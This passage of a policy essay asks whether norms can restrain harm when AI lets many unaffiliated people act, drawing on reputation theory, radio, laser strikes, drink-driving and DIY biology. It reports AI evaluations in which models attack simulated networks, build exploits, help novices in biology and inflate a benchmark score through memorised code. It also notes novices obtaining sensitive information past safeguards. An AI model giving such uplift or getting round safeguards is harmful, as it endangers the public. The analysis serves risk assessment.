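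Wolitzky explains that the simplest version also assumes that people see exactly what their partners do, make no mistakes and all follow the same strategy. Without these assumptions, a single mistake could start the collapse. The economist Glenn Ellison found a way for communities to restart cooperation after a mistake, but it works only if mistakes are rare compared with the size of the group. In a population of millions, some people will be making mistakes at almost any moment.

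People who always cheat are an even bigger problem. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) assume that each member of a group has a fixed, independent chance of being someone who always cheats, and that members cannot identify each other. They prove that cooperation almost disappears once the group is large enough, even if that chance is small and everyone else is extremely patient.

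The reason is that one more cheat barely changes what the other members observe. When an ordinary member starts cheating, the others see what they would have seen if the group contained one more habitual cheat. If a very large group is expected to contain 100 habitual cheats, the paper's formula implies that an extra one changes the probability of any given observation by at most about four percentage points. The size of the group therefore makes p in the reputation condition tiny. Ordinary members risk little by cheating, and if they all reason this way, they all cheat.

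This proof works only if people are unsure how many habitual cheats there are. If everyone knew that the number was even, for example, one more cheat would be obvious. Real groups rarely have such precise knowledge.

Letting people recognise each other helps less than one might hope. Two people who meet often can punish each other without the community's help, but in a large population most pairs meet rarely. Wolitzky argues that the community must then aim its sanctions at particular people, which requires much information and communication. Rewards do not remove the need for sanctions. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) find that large groups cannot sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some members never contribute, even when the group can pay those who do.

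Kandori's second result, which relies on labels, is therefore more useful for large populations. But somebody has to issue the labels, keep them accurate and make sure people check them. The auction site eBay does this with ratings, and even there honest ratings were hard to obtain. In data from 2006 and 2007, sellers retaliated against buyers who had rated them badly, which gave dissatisfied buyers a reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay switched to a system in which only sellers received ratings.

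Acquaintances can sometimes substitute for a label. Wolitzky describes a study of two shantytown communities in Lima, Peru, where residents' willingness to lend depended partly on chains of mutual friends. If Ana knows Bruno and Bruno knows Carla, Bruno can vouch for Carla to Ana, because Carla would damage her friendship with him if she didn't repay. The least valuable friendship in the chain limits how much Ana can safely lend. Introductions might bring newcomers into a scientific or technical community in a similar way. But the two communities in Lima had only several hundred residents, and a person whose only adviser is an AI model has no friendship to put at risk.

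### Names that people can throw away

A label also does little to restrain its owner if they can discard it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who joined an online group for people with eating disorders and invented an illness and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group, and was last reported to be claiming that she was dying of AIDS.

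Friedman and Resnick modeled this problem. In each round, random pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see each username's past behavior. If players must keep their usernames, they can sustain nearly complete cooperation by briefly punishing anyone who cheats. But if a new username is free, a player can cheat, change usernames and return as an apparent newcomer.

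The solution is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time. Newcomers put up with it because they will be treated better later, and a player with a good record then has no reason to give it up. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. Real communities have gentler versions. For example, people who traded cards for the game *Magic* by post expected the newcomer to send a card first.

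Dues are unfair to honest newcomers and waste some of the benefits of cooperation, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement in their model can do much better in a large population with occasional mistakes. On average, each player loses a little over half a point over her whole stay, or about 5% of the possible total if people stay for ten rounds on average and 14% if they stay for four. The proof requires an average stay of more than three rounds. It doesn't cover someone who tries a tool for one weekend, because she has no reason to care about better treatment next month.

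An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to stop a wealthy person from repeatedly buying new names may keep poorer people out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym for each community. An intermediary would check that she had not already received one, and encryption would prevent it from learning which pseudonym was hers. Her identity would stay private, but she could not get a second permanent pseudonym to escape her record. She could return under an ordinary username, but others would have good reason not to trust it.

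Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that the desire for esteem still supports norms among people who use pseudonyms. They can escape disapproval more easily by dropping a pseudonym, but they may value the respect they have earned under it. This argument works best for people who take part in a community, because others can only esteem them for what they see them do.

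All these arrangements also assume that the harm from one betrayal is limited. In Friedman and Resnick's game, when a player cheats, her partner loses two points, and the community can learn from the experience and carry on. They remark that if one malicious act could bring down a social order, somebody would probably do it for fun, and they mention computer viruses. A community can protect itself from a new trader by trusting her less, but this doesn't work against somebody who can release a pathogen, because she doesn't need anyone's trust. To guard against harm that one person can cause alone, a community would have to make newcomers earn its trust before they gained the ability to cause it.

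### Ostrom and the need for boundaries

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had already managed to cooperate. Some had shared pastures or irrigation systems for centuries without dividing them into private property or handing them to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she drew eight design principles from the arrangements that had lasted.

Her first principle is that a group needs clear boundaries, so that everybody knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Without them, fishermen who limit their catch may just leave more fish for outsiders. The rules should also suit local conditions, and most of the people they affect should be able to help change them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders, and members can settle disputes cheaply. Governments must at least let the group organise itself, and large systems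 work through smaller groups nested within them.

Ostrom meant the principles to explain why some institutions lasted, and never claimed they would guarantee success elsewhere. The groups she studied ranged from about 50 people to 15,000. Their members depended heavily on the resource, expected to stay and could often see what their neighbours took. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, cite her book among works showing that the threat of exclusion is powerful in small groups whose members can observe each other accurately.

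The harm in her cases also accumulated over many small violations. One extra cow does not ruin a meadow, so a village can punish a first offense with a small fine. That penalty would be inadequate for a single act that might start an epidemic.

Her principle of nested groups is the most promising one for large populations because it doesn't require millions of people to know each other. Many small clubs could each watch their own members and follow common rules. But no club would watch the people who belong to none of them. The company that runs an AI model can at least treat its account holders as a defined group, but nobody has a list of the people who download an open-weight model, which they can run without the developer's supervision.

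### Amateur radio and citizens' band

American radio in the 1970s had one group of users with ties of membership, reputation and peer contact, and a much larger group with few of these ties. Amateur radio operators had to pass an examination, which at the time included Morse code. They had to give their assigned call signs on the air, so other operators could identify anyone who caused trouble. Clubs taught beginners, and volunteers listened for violations and notified the people responsible. There were about 300,000 licensed amateurs in the mid-1970s.

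Citizens' band (CB) was a short-range radio service for the general public. Users needed a licence but could get one by filling in a form. After the oil crisis of 1973, truck drivers used CB to find fuel and to warn each other about police enforcing the new 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, and millions of other drivers bought sets. The number of licences rose from under a million in the early 1970s to more than ten million by the end of the decade, and many other users never applied for one.

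CB radio users were supposed to give their call signs, keep conversations short and limit their transmitting power. Many used nicknames instead, talked for as long as they liked and bought illegal amplifiers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio, could not keep up with the violations. In 1983 it stopped requiring individual CB licences. The technical rules remained, but the FCC no longer had even an incomplete list of users.

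This contrast supports the claim that ties matter, but it cannot show how much, because the amateurs might have behaved better even without call signs and clubs. The examination selected people who were keen on radio, and an amateur who lost her licence lost something she had studied for. Many CB users also had a reason to hide their identities, because they were helping each other break the speed limit.

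CB radio users did develop some norms. Truckers gathered on channel 19, for instance, and joining them helped drivers who wanted to hear about the road ahead. Persuading people to give up a long conversation for the benefit of strangers was much harder. A deference norm is more like giving up the conversation, since the person who holds back loses something and other people receive most of the benefit.

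Most of the harm on CB came from crowding, which grew a little with each extra talker. One person with a powerful amplifier could block a channel nearby, but only while transmitting. So when the FCC gave up on licensing, the worst result was a service that many people found too noisy to use.

### Lasers and aircraft

Laser pointers are cheap, and people can buy one without joining anything. A beam from the ground can dazzle a pilot landing at night from more than a mile away. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes how many laser strikes pilots report each year.

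| Year | Reported laser strikes |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,527 |
| 2012 | 3,482 |
| 2014 | 3,894 |
| 2015 | 7,346 |
| 2018 | 5,663 |
| 2021 | 9,723 |
| 2023 | 13,304 |
| 2024 | 12,840 |
| 2025 | 10,994 |

In 2012, Congress made aiming a laser at an aircraft a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Reports of laser strikes still almost doubled between 2014 and 2015. Cheaper and more powerful lasers probably contributed to the long-term rise, but pilots may also have become more willing to report strikes, so the figures do not measure exactly how often people aimed lasers at aircraft.

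Pilots reported an average of 36 laser strikes a day in 2023, which is consistent with nearly all owners of laser pointers behaving well. If Americans own ten million laser pointers (an invented number) and a different person was responsible for each strike, then more than 99.8% of owners aimed at no aircraft that year.

People who point lasers at aircraft have little reason to expect punishment. *Aviation Safety* (2022), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, examined about 27,000 laser strikes reported between July 2016 and September 2020. The authorities identified only 232 people, about one for every 116 strikes. Federal prosecutors charged 44 people and convicted 40, of whom 15 went to prison. The FAA separately fined 70 people. Even if all 70 had paid the largest fine, $27,338, the average would have been only about $71 per reported strike.

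Repeat offenders and people who target the police run a higher risk than these averages suggest. In most cases where the authorities identified somebody, the laser had hit a police or media aircraft. A helicopter can stay overhead and film the person until officers arrive, whereas an airliner has to keep flying. Detection therefore depends heavily on whether the victim can watch the offender, and a person who misuses an AI model at home is more like someone who aims at an airliner.

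Laser strikes fell in 2025 for the second year in a row. FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026) attributes the 2025 fall to pilots' reports, which helped the agency work with local communities and police in the places with the most strikes. That would fit the reputation condition, because better information can raise the chance of detection. However, the 2025 total was higher than in any year before 2023, and the agency was assessing its own programme. Only about 12% of the strikes reported in the year to May 2021 led to a completed FAA questionnaire, according to GAO, and the FAA did not routinely share the answers with local police.

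In principle, one person could bring down an airliner by shining a laser at it at the wrong moment. As of August 2022, though, the authorities knew of no accident caused by a laser, after around 70,000 reported strikes. This record is reassuring, but it is statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 1 in 23,000 per strike, or roughly one accident every two years at the 2025 rate of strikes.

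As long as the risk from each strike is this small, the total risk is roughly the sum of the individual risks, so a norm that most people follow is worth having even though thousands break it.

### Drink-driving

Restraint has spread much more successfully among drivers. In 1982 about 21,000 Americans died in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%. By 2019 the number had fallen to about 10,000, although Americans drove roughly twice as many miles in total. Safer cars explain some of this, but they also save lives in crashes where every driver is sober. The share of road deaths that involved a driver at or above this level fell too, from 48% to 28%.

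Attitudes changed considerably over the same period. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded by a bereaved mother in 1980, helped make drunk driving shameful, where people had often treated it as a joke. Choosing one person in a group to stay sober became normal. But the law changed as well. Every state had raised its drinking age to 21 by 1988, and by the mid-2000s they had all made it illegal to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%.

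Policing deserves part of the credit. Reviews of the evidence have found that sobriety checkpoints reduce alcohol-related crashes by about a fifth, and that lowering the legal limit to 0.08% reduced alcohol-related deaths by about 7%. Subtracting these figures from the total would not isolate the norm's effect, because arrests helped make drink-driving shameful, and people who thought it shameful voted for stricter laws.

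Britain's experience suggests that policing alone has a less lasting effect. The government introduced roadside breath tests in 1967 with heavy publicity, and night-time casualties dropped steeply. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that the effect then faded, and he thought drivers had learned how unlikely they were to be tested. The p in the reputation condition is the perceived chance of detection, and publicity can raise it only until people learn the real chance from experience.

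Drunk drivers in the United States are also unlikely to be arrested on any one journey. Police made about a million drink-driving arrests in 2016, while Americans drove drunk more than 100 million times a year, according to survey estimates. That is about one arrest per 100 journeys, similar to the proportion of laser strikes after which someone is identified. But many people drive drunk repeatedly. If each journey carried an independent 1% risk, someone who drove drunk every week would have about a 40% chance of being arrested within a year.

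Drinkers are also often with other people. A friend or bartender who sees that someone is about to drive can offer her a lift or take her keys. This peer contact comes when it is most useful and requires no expertise. The drink-driving norm spread to millions of people partly because drinkers already had company who could object. People who aim lasers from their gardens at night may be alone, as may many people who use AI models.

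A drunk driver can kill several people, but the total harm across a country is the sum of the harm each driver does, so fewer drunk drivers mean fewer deaths. The norm against drunk driving can therefore count as a success even though Americans still break it more than 100 million times a year.

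## How many people AI makes capable

OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models reach more than one billion active users, CTV News reported. The argument's fourth premise, that AI gives many people without professional ties the ability to act, depends on how many people could use it to cause a given kind of harm. The number of users is a poor measure of this, because many people open ChatGPT for help with an email or a recipe.

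### From a billion users to one act

It helps to count four groups separately:

- **Users** can open an AI system and ask it for help.
- **Capable** users could carry out a particular harmful act with that help, but not without it.
- **Willing** users are capable and would also consider the act, whether out of good intentions, carelessness or malice.
- **Finishers** would see it through to the end.

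Suppose that one user in 1,000 is capable of some harmful act, that one in 1,000 of the capable is willing, and that one in 1,000 of the willing would complete it. Among a billion users, one person on average would complete the act. These shares are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is to the estimates. If each share were three times as large, 27 people would complete it. If each were a third as large, there would be only about a 4% chance that anyone would. When one person is enough to cause a disaster, it is nearly certain in the first case and unlikely in the second.

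People who badly want to do something will spend months learning how, pay for a better model and buy equipment, so willing people are more likely than average to become capable. Multiplying the share of the whole population that is willing by the share that is capable therefore underestimates how many people are both.

Many people drop out even when they have good reasons to continue. In 2016, only about one in six of HackerOne's registered users had submitted a report, although they had signed up to look for flaws and could hope to be paid. A difficult, unpaid project that takes months presumably loses a larger share.

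In the formula for many independent actors, N lies somewhere between the number of people capable of taking a step and the number willing to take it, because a person who never thinks of the step cannot misjudge it.

### Software

Someone looking for software flaws needs little more than a computer. She can download many programs for free and test them on her own machine. If an attempt fails, she has lost some time but can try again at once. An AI model can also do most of the work itself by reading the code, running tests and correcting its own mistakes, so her skill matters less than it would if she had to carry out the model's advice by hand.

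Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimates the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of about sixfold a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI does not know whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump. An independent study by Lyptus Research, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

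AISI also has models attack simulated networks. One imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. However, neither network had defenders, and the models started with access to the inside. The estimates of task length are also weak, because AISI's collection contains only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

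Specialists set up these tests, and the results don't show what a beginner could do with the same models. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, come a little closer to showing that. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a smaller version of the model public information about known flaws. The model built a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. The humans were security researchers, who knew what to ask for and could tell whether the result was genuine, but they spent only those 20 minutes applying their expertise.

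Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making open-weight models look dangerous. Epoch AI, a research organisation that does not sell models, reached a similar result. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Some tests also appear to overstate what models can do. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. In one, the model was given 13 multistage attack scenarios. It refused none and completed three at least once. In another, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model can find a planted flaw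 by comparing the altered code with the original it has memorised, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. A high score for finding planted flaws may therefore overstate how many previously unknown flaws the model would find.

### Laboratory biology

The best evidence on beginners comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used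 a virus not known to cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

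The trial was too small to rule out a useful gain, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. But it gives some indication of how large the gain could have been. The upper end of the interval for the core tasks together was 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% who succeeded without AI, that gives about 15%, so more than four in five beginners would still have failed. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. Most of the evidence for the fourth premise was expert worry, and here the experts expected a much larger effect than the trial found.

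The participants also had help that someone working at home would lack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, paid people for their time, and didn't require them to combine the separate tasks into one project. Even so, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions.

AI helps beginners much more with work they can do on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on written biology problems as novices with the internet alone. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. So far more people can obtain such information than can use it in a laboratory.

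By December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found that models outperformed PhD-level experts on questions about troubleshooting experiments. Yet such models did little for people in a real laboratory. The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by watching others and practising. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which fits this explanation.

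However, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. The trial's results are consistent with this. More than half of the beginners learned to keep cells alive, even without AI, although experts had thought this depended heavily on tacit knowledge. They did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

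How long the trial's result stays relevant depends on why the beginners failed. If they mainly lacked manual skill, better models would change little, but if they failed partly because they followed bad advice, a better model could help them as soon as it came out. The trial ended in August 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Its 5.2% is the best available figure for beginners with AI, but it is probably too low for the models people use now.

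Newer tests suggest that AI's help still depends on who is asking. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a trained biologist is much more likely than a beginner to supply the right hint. Even professionals get limited help with hands-on lab work, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

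In biology, most of the people AI makes capable probably already have some training and a laboratory, such as students, technicians and researchers from neighbouring fields. They resemble the biochemists who took up recombinant DNA in 1973. Most of them have a supervisor and an employer, so they do not fit the fourth premise well. Someone working at home with an AI model fits it fully but is much less likely to succeed.

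### Who can use the strongest models

Developers also limit who can use their strongest cyber features. OpenAI was preparing a trusted access programme in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In September 2026 it said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Registration keeps the group of users small and gives them access they could lose.

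Open-weight models limit how long this can last. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove its safeguards. Several organisations have tried to measure how far such models trail closed ones. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests.

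| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber ability | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

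None of these estimates covers biology specifically. It is also unclear whether the gap in cyber ability is still closing. AISI's July figure was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's October figure is no shorter than AISI's July one. Individual tests also disagree. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, against 56 for Mythos Preview, which had appeared only about four months earlier. But The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in joint testing by the British and American institutes.

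Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, an arrangement that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described when the company announced the model. After the two weeks, anyone could download the weights. That gives software maintainers very little time to prepare. A lag of four to seven months is more useful. The biologists of 1974 needed about that long to agree on recommendations, though they were far fewer and easier to identify.

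Cost will not keep the number of capable people low for long. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, is too large for an ordinary home computer, but people can rent the hardware or pay a company that runs the model. In AISI's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best closed models within a year.

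### Hundreds, thousands or millions

Nobody has counted the capable people in biology or software. The evidence supports only rough order-of-magnitude estimates, which differ more from one act to another than between the two fields as a whole.

| Act | People AI makes capable | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a plausible report of a software flaw | Millions | Has already happened |
| Turning a publicly known flaw into a working attack | Perhaps hundreds of thousands | Months |
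| Breaking into a well-defended network | Probably hundreds or thousands | Months, as open-weight models catch up |
| Getting good written answers about sensitive biology | Millions | Has already happened |
| Making a dangerous virus | Probably hundreds or thousands, mostly with some training | Uncertain, probably slower |

Anyone with an AI account can produce a bug report that looks genuine, which is why so many reached maintainers so quickly. Building attacks from known flaws requires someone who can direct the model and check its work. Tens of millions of people write software, so if one in a hundred could do this, hundreds of thousands of people could build such attacks. It is harder to judge how many could use AI to break into well-defended networks, because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. Access to the models most likely to succeed against real defences is restricted, but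 open-weight models may match them within months.

The estimate for viruses is the least certain and matters most. The trial found no measurable increase in the number of beginners who could complete the core tasks, even with free use of a laboratory. People with some training and a suitable laboratory who lack only good advice could well number in the thousands, which is still far fewer than millions.

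The fourth premise is true of software, where AI has already given new abilities to very many people without professional ties, but much of the harm they can do is additive. The premise is much weaker for engineered viruses, where one release could be enough. Professional norms can reach most members of a group of a few thousand trained people, but judging by the numbers for single-actor harm, even a group that small would probably need laboratory controls too.

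A repeat of the trial with current models could overturn this conclusion. If a third of the beginners with AI completed the core tasks, the capable group would no longer consist mainly of trained people, and laboratory access would become the main limit on its size. Developers could restrict the models that enabled this, but if open-weight models trail in biology by about as much as they do overall, those restrictions would be effective for less than a year.

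## Bringing newcomers under a norm: amateur biology

Some people were doing biology outside universities and companies, which they call do-it-yourself (DIY) biology, long before anyone could ask an AI model for laboratory advice. Organisers of DIY biology spent more than a decade trying to give newcomers the membership and peer contact that professional biologists get from their jobs. Their efforts test the argument's fifth premise, that nothing can replace professional ties in maintaining restraint.

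### From kitchens to shared laboratories

In *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*, Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013) trace the amateur biology movement to people close to synthetic biology, which treats the design of organisms as a kind of engineering. Around 2008 Jason Bobe, who worked for the geneticist George Church, and Mackenzie Cowell started DIYbio.org, an online message board. They used it to announce meetings in bars, where small groups tried simple experiments such as extracting DNA from strawberries. The recession brought in disaffected graduates and skilled professionals, and biotechnology companies that were shrinking sold their used equipment on eBay.

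Within about two years, people who had worked in kitchens and garages were pooling their money to open community laboratories, which rely on volunteers, membership fees and paid classes. The first, Genspace, opened in Brooklyn, and BioCurious followed in Sunnyvale, California. By 2013 there were at least 14 in Europe and North America.

The American authorities were suspicious at first. FBI agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008, according to *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023). From 2009 the bureau instead sent observers to the amateurs' meetings, and it later held conferences with the amateurs. The conferences gave laboratory directors an agent they knew and could call about a suspicious visitor, and helped agents recognise false alarms.

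### What the codes of 2011 left out

DIYbio.org held two meetings in 2011 to write a code of ethics. Delegates from five European countries met in London in May, and members of six North American groups met in San Francisco in July. The London meeting aimed for an "aspirational" code, according to the organisation's page *Codes*. *DIYbio Code of Ethics* reproduces both codes. Each fits on a page, and both include the principles of open access to biotechnology, transparency, public education, safety and peaceful purposes. The North Americans added respect for the environment and praise for tinkering. The Europeans added several duties towards other people, including to listen to concerns, remain accountable and "know you don't know everything".

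Both codes contain the same three words on safety, "Adopt safe practices." Neither defines a safe practice, lists any experiment to avoid, specifies whom to ask or sets a penalty. The biologists' letter of 1974 was much more specific about what people should not do. The codes also lack a full deference norm. Under the European code, an amateur should listen when others object to her plan, but the code gives no guidance on what to do if she still disagrees.

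The codes settled little, as a 2013 project to make a glowing plant showed. Its team raised almost $500,000 from the public and promised seeds to more than 6,000 backers. Supporters could cite the codes' principles of open access and tinkering, while critics could cite respect for the environment. Technical failure settled the matter when the team ran out of money without delivering the plants.

Some amateurs also questioned who had the right to write a code. A participant's notes on diyhpl.us (2011) record the objection that closed, in-person meetings could not represent a community that was mainly online. The notes also include a warning that DIYbio.org would split if such a code became mandatory. The code stayed voluntary, and nobody has formally revised either version since. In 2019, an international meeting adopted a longer ethics document, but wrote its 12 principles as questions, such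 as how members would hold each other accountable.

### What the laboratories added

Community laboratories turned "safe practices" into rules that people could apply. At Genspace, the directors assess each new member and project, and consult a committee of professors and biosafety officers when they lack the expertise. BioCurious requires members to declare their materials in advance, keep genetically modified organisms in the laboratory and not inject anyone. Everyone who works in its laboratory must take a safety orientation, whatever their training, and a committee can change or reject a planned experiment that uses unfamiliar organisms, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. Most community laboratories allow only biosafety level 1 work, with organisms that don't normally cause disease, although at least one in Berkeley permits level 2.

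Newcomers get a good deal in return. In 2013, lab membership cost about $85 to $100 a month and included the use of equipment and informal teaching from people at neighbouring benches, who could also see what the newcomer was doing. Reviewers rarely need to forbid anything. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023) cites a biosafety specialist who had refused a researcher outright perhaps only four or five times in a whole career, because there is nearly always a safer way to do the experiment.

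The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), which began as a university course in 2003, offers students a similar exchange. Teams receive a kit of standard DNA parts, access to DNA synthesis and a place at a yearly gathering in Paris, according to a 2025 *Meeting report*. In return, they must let reviewers examine their materials and planned experiments, and a safety committee looks more closely at anything worrying, as *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* describes. Moon (2022) reports in *iGEM 2021* that the competition had 7,314 participants in 2021, including teams from community laboratories. But nobody can enter without a team. *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula* reports that even iGEM participants had gaps in their knowledge of how others might misuse biological research.

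People working alone had fewer options. In 2013 DIYbio.org launched Ask a Biosafety Expert, a free service in which volunteer professionals answered questions from anyone. For amateurs with no laboratory to join, it was the closest thing to peer contact. It closed because of the cost of liability insurance, and DIYbio.org became largely inactive in 2018. Community biologists published a 260-page safety handbook in 2020 that includes advice for home laboratories, but someone working alone could misunderstand it without anyone noticing.

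### Where amateurs work

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published the first survey of DIY biologists, by Grushkin and colleagues, in 2013. They received 359 responses, which they estimated to be 8–12% of all DIY biologists, and 82% of respondents lived in the United States. For a later survey, reported in *Extra-institutional science*, Eireiner (2025) collected 152 responses between March and November 2021. In both surveys, respondents could name more than one place of work.

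| Place of work | 2013 survey (305 answers) | 2021 survey (107 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Community laboratory | 46% | 53% |
| Hackerspace (shared technology workshop) | 35% | Not listed |
| University, company or government laboratory | 28% | 20% academic, 13% company |
| Own home | 26% | 50% |
| Own home only | 8% | Not reported |

In 2013, about seven in ten people who worked at home also worked somewhere else, so they probably had colleagues who could question their plans. The share working at home was almost twice as high in 2021, but this may reflect laboratory closures during the pandemic or differences between the surveys rather than a lasting move towards home laboratories.

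The 8% who worked only at home matter most for the fifth premise, and the true share was probably higher. Grushkin and colleagues found their respondents through the DIYbio.org message board, the forums of shared laboratories and community leaders, so someone who had never contacted any of these was unlikely to hear of the survey. Even 8% of the estimated community of 3,000 to 4,000 would be around 240 to 320 people.

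The answers about safety were mostly reassuring. Only 12 of 210 respondents had recently done work that called for more than the basic precautions, and most of those had used human cells. But eight of 212 took their waste to university laboratories, perhaps without permission, and some people carried parts of experiments between laboratories. A quarter favoured more government oversight at the time, and 43% favoured it for the future. All these answers were self-reported, and nobody inspected the respondents' workspaces.

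### Those the codes did not bind

During a 2017 livestream, Josiah Zayner injected himself with DNA meant to make his muscles grow. It did not work. Zayner has a doctorate in biophysics and sells gene-editing kits through his company, The Odin, so he had both training and contacts.

That year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared it illegal to sell gene therapies, or kits for making them, for people to use on themselves without its approval. In 2019 California required sellers of gene therapy kits to warn buyers on the label not to use them on themselves. Both measures applied to sales, not to what people do at home. Mehlman and colleagues cite a report that no kit on sale met California's definition, and write that the FDA had taken no enforcement action against any individual experimenter.

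Other amateurs mainly tried to distance themselves from Josiah Zayner. Several Canadians did so in interviews for *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025), and one thought regulators trusted community laboratories because "we're not Josiah Zayner". This may have protected the laboratories' reputation, but it gave Zayner little reason to stop, because he didn't need their facilities and had his own audience. In 2018 another man injected himself with a homemade herpes treatment, also on a livestream.

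When people made their own vaccines in 2020, the community had an occasion to turn someone away. Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform, had become the main meeting place for amateurs working on COVID-19. Anyone could join and propose a project, and some early proposals alarmed experienced members. In March 2020 JOGL's leaders set up a safety board, which published 15 pages of guidelines within weeks. These ruled out tests on people or animals without the relevant approval. However, most of the board's members wanted only to advise. Some doubted they had the authority to do more, and others feared liability if a project they had approved hurt someone.

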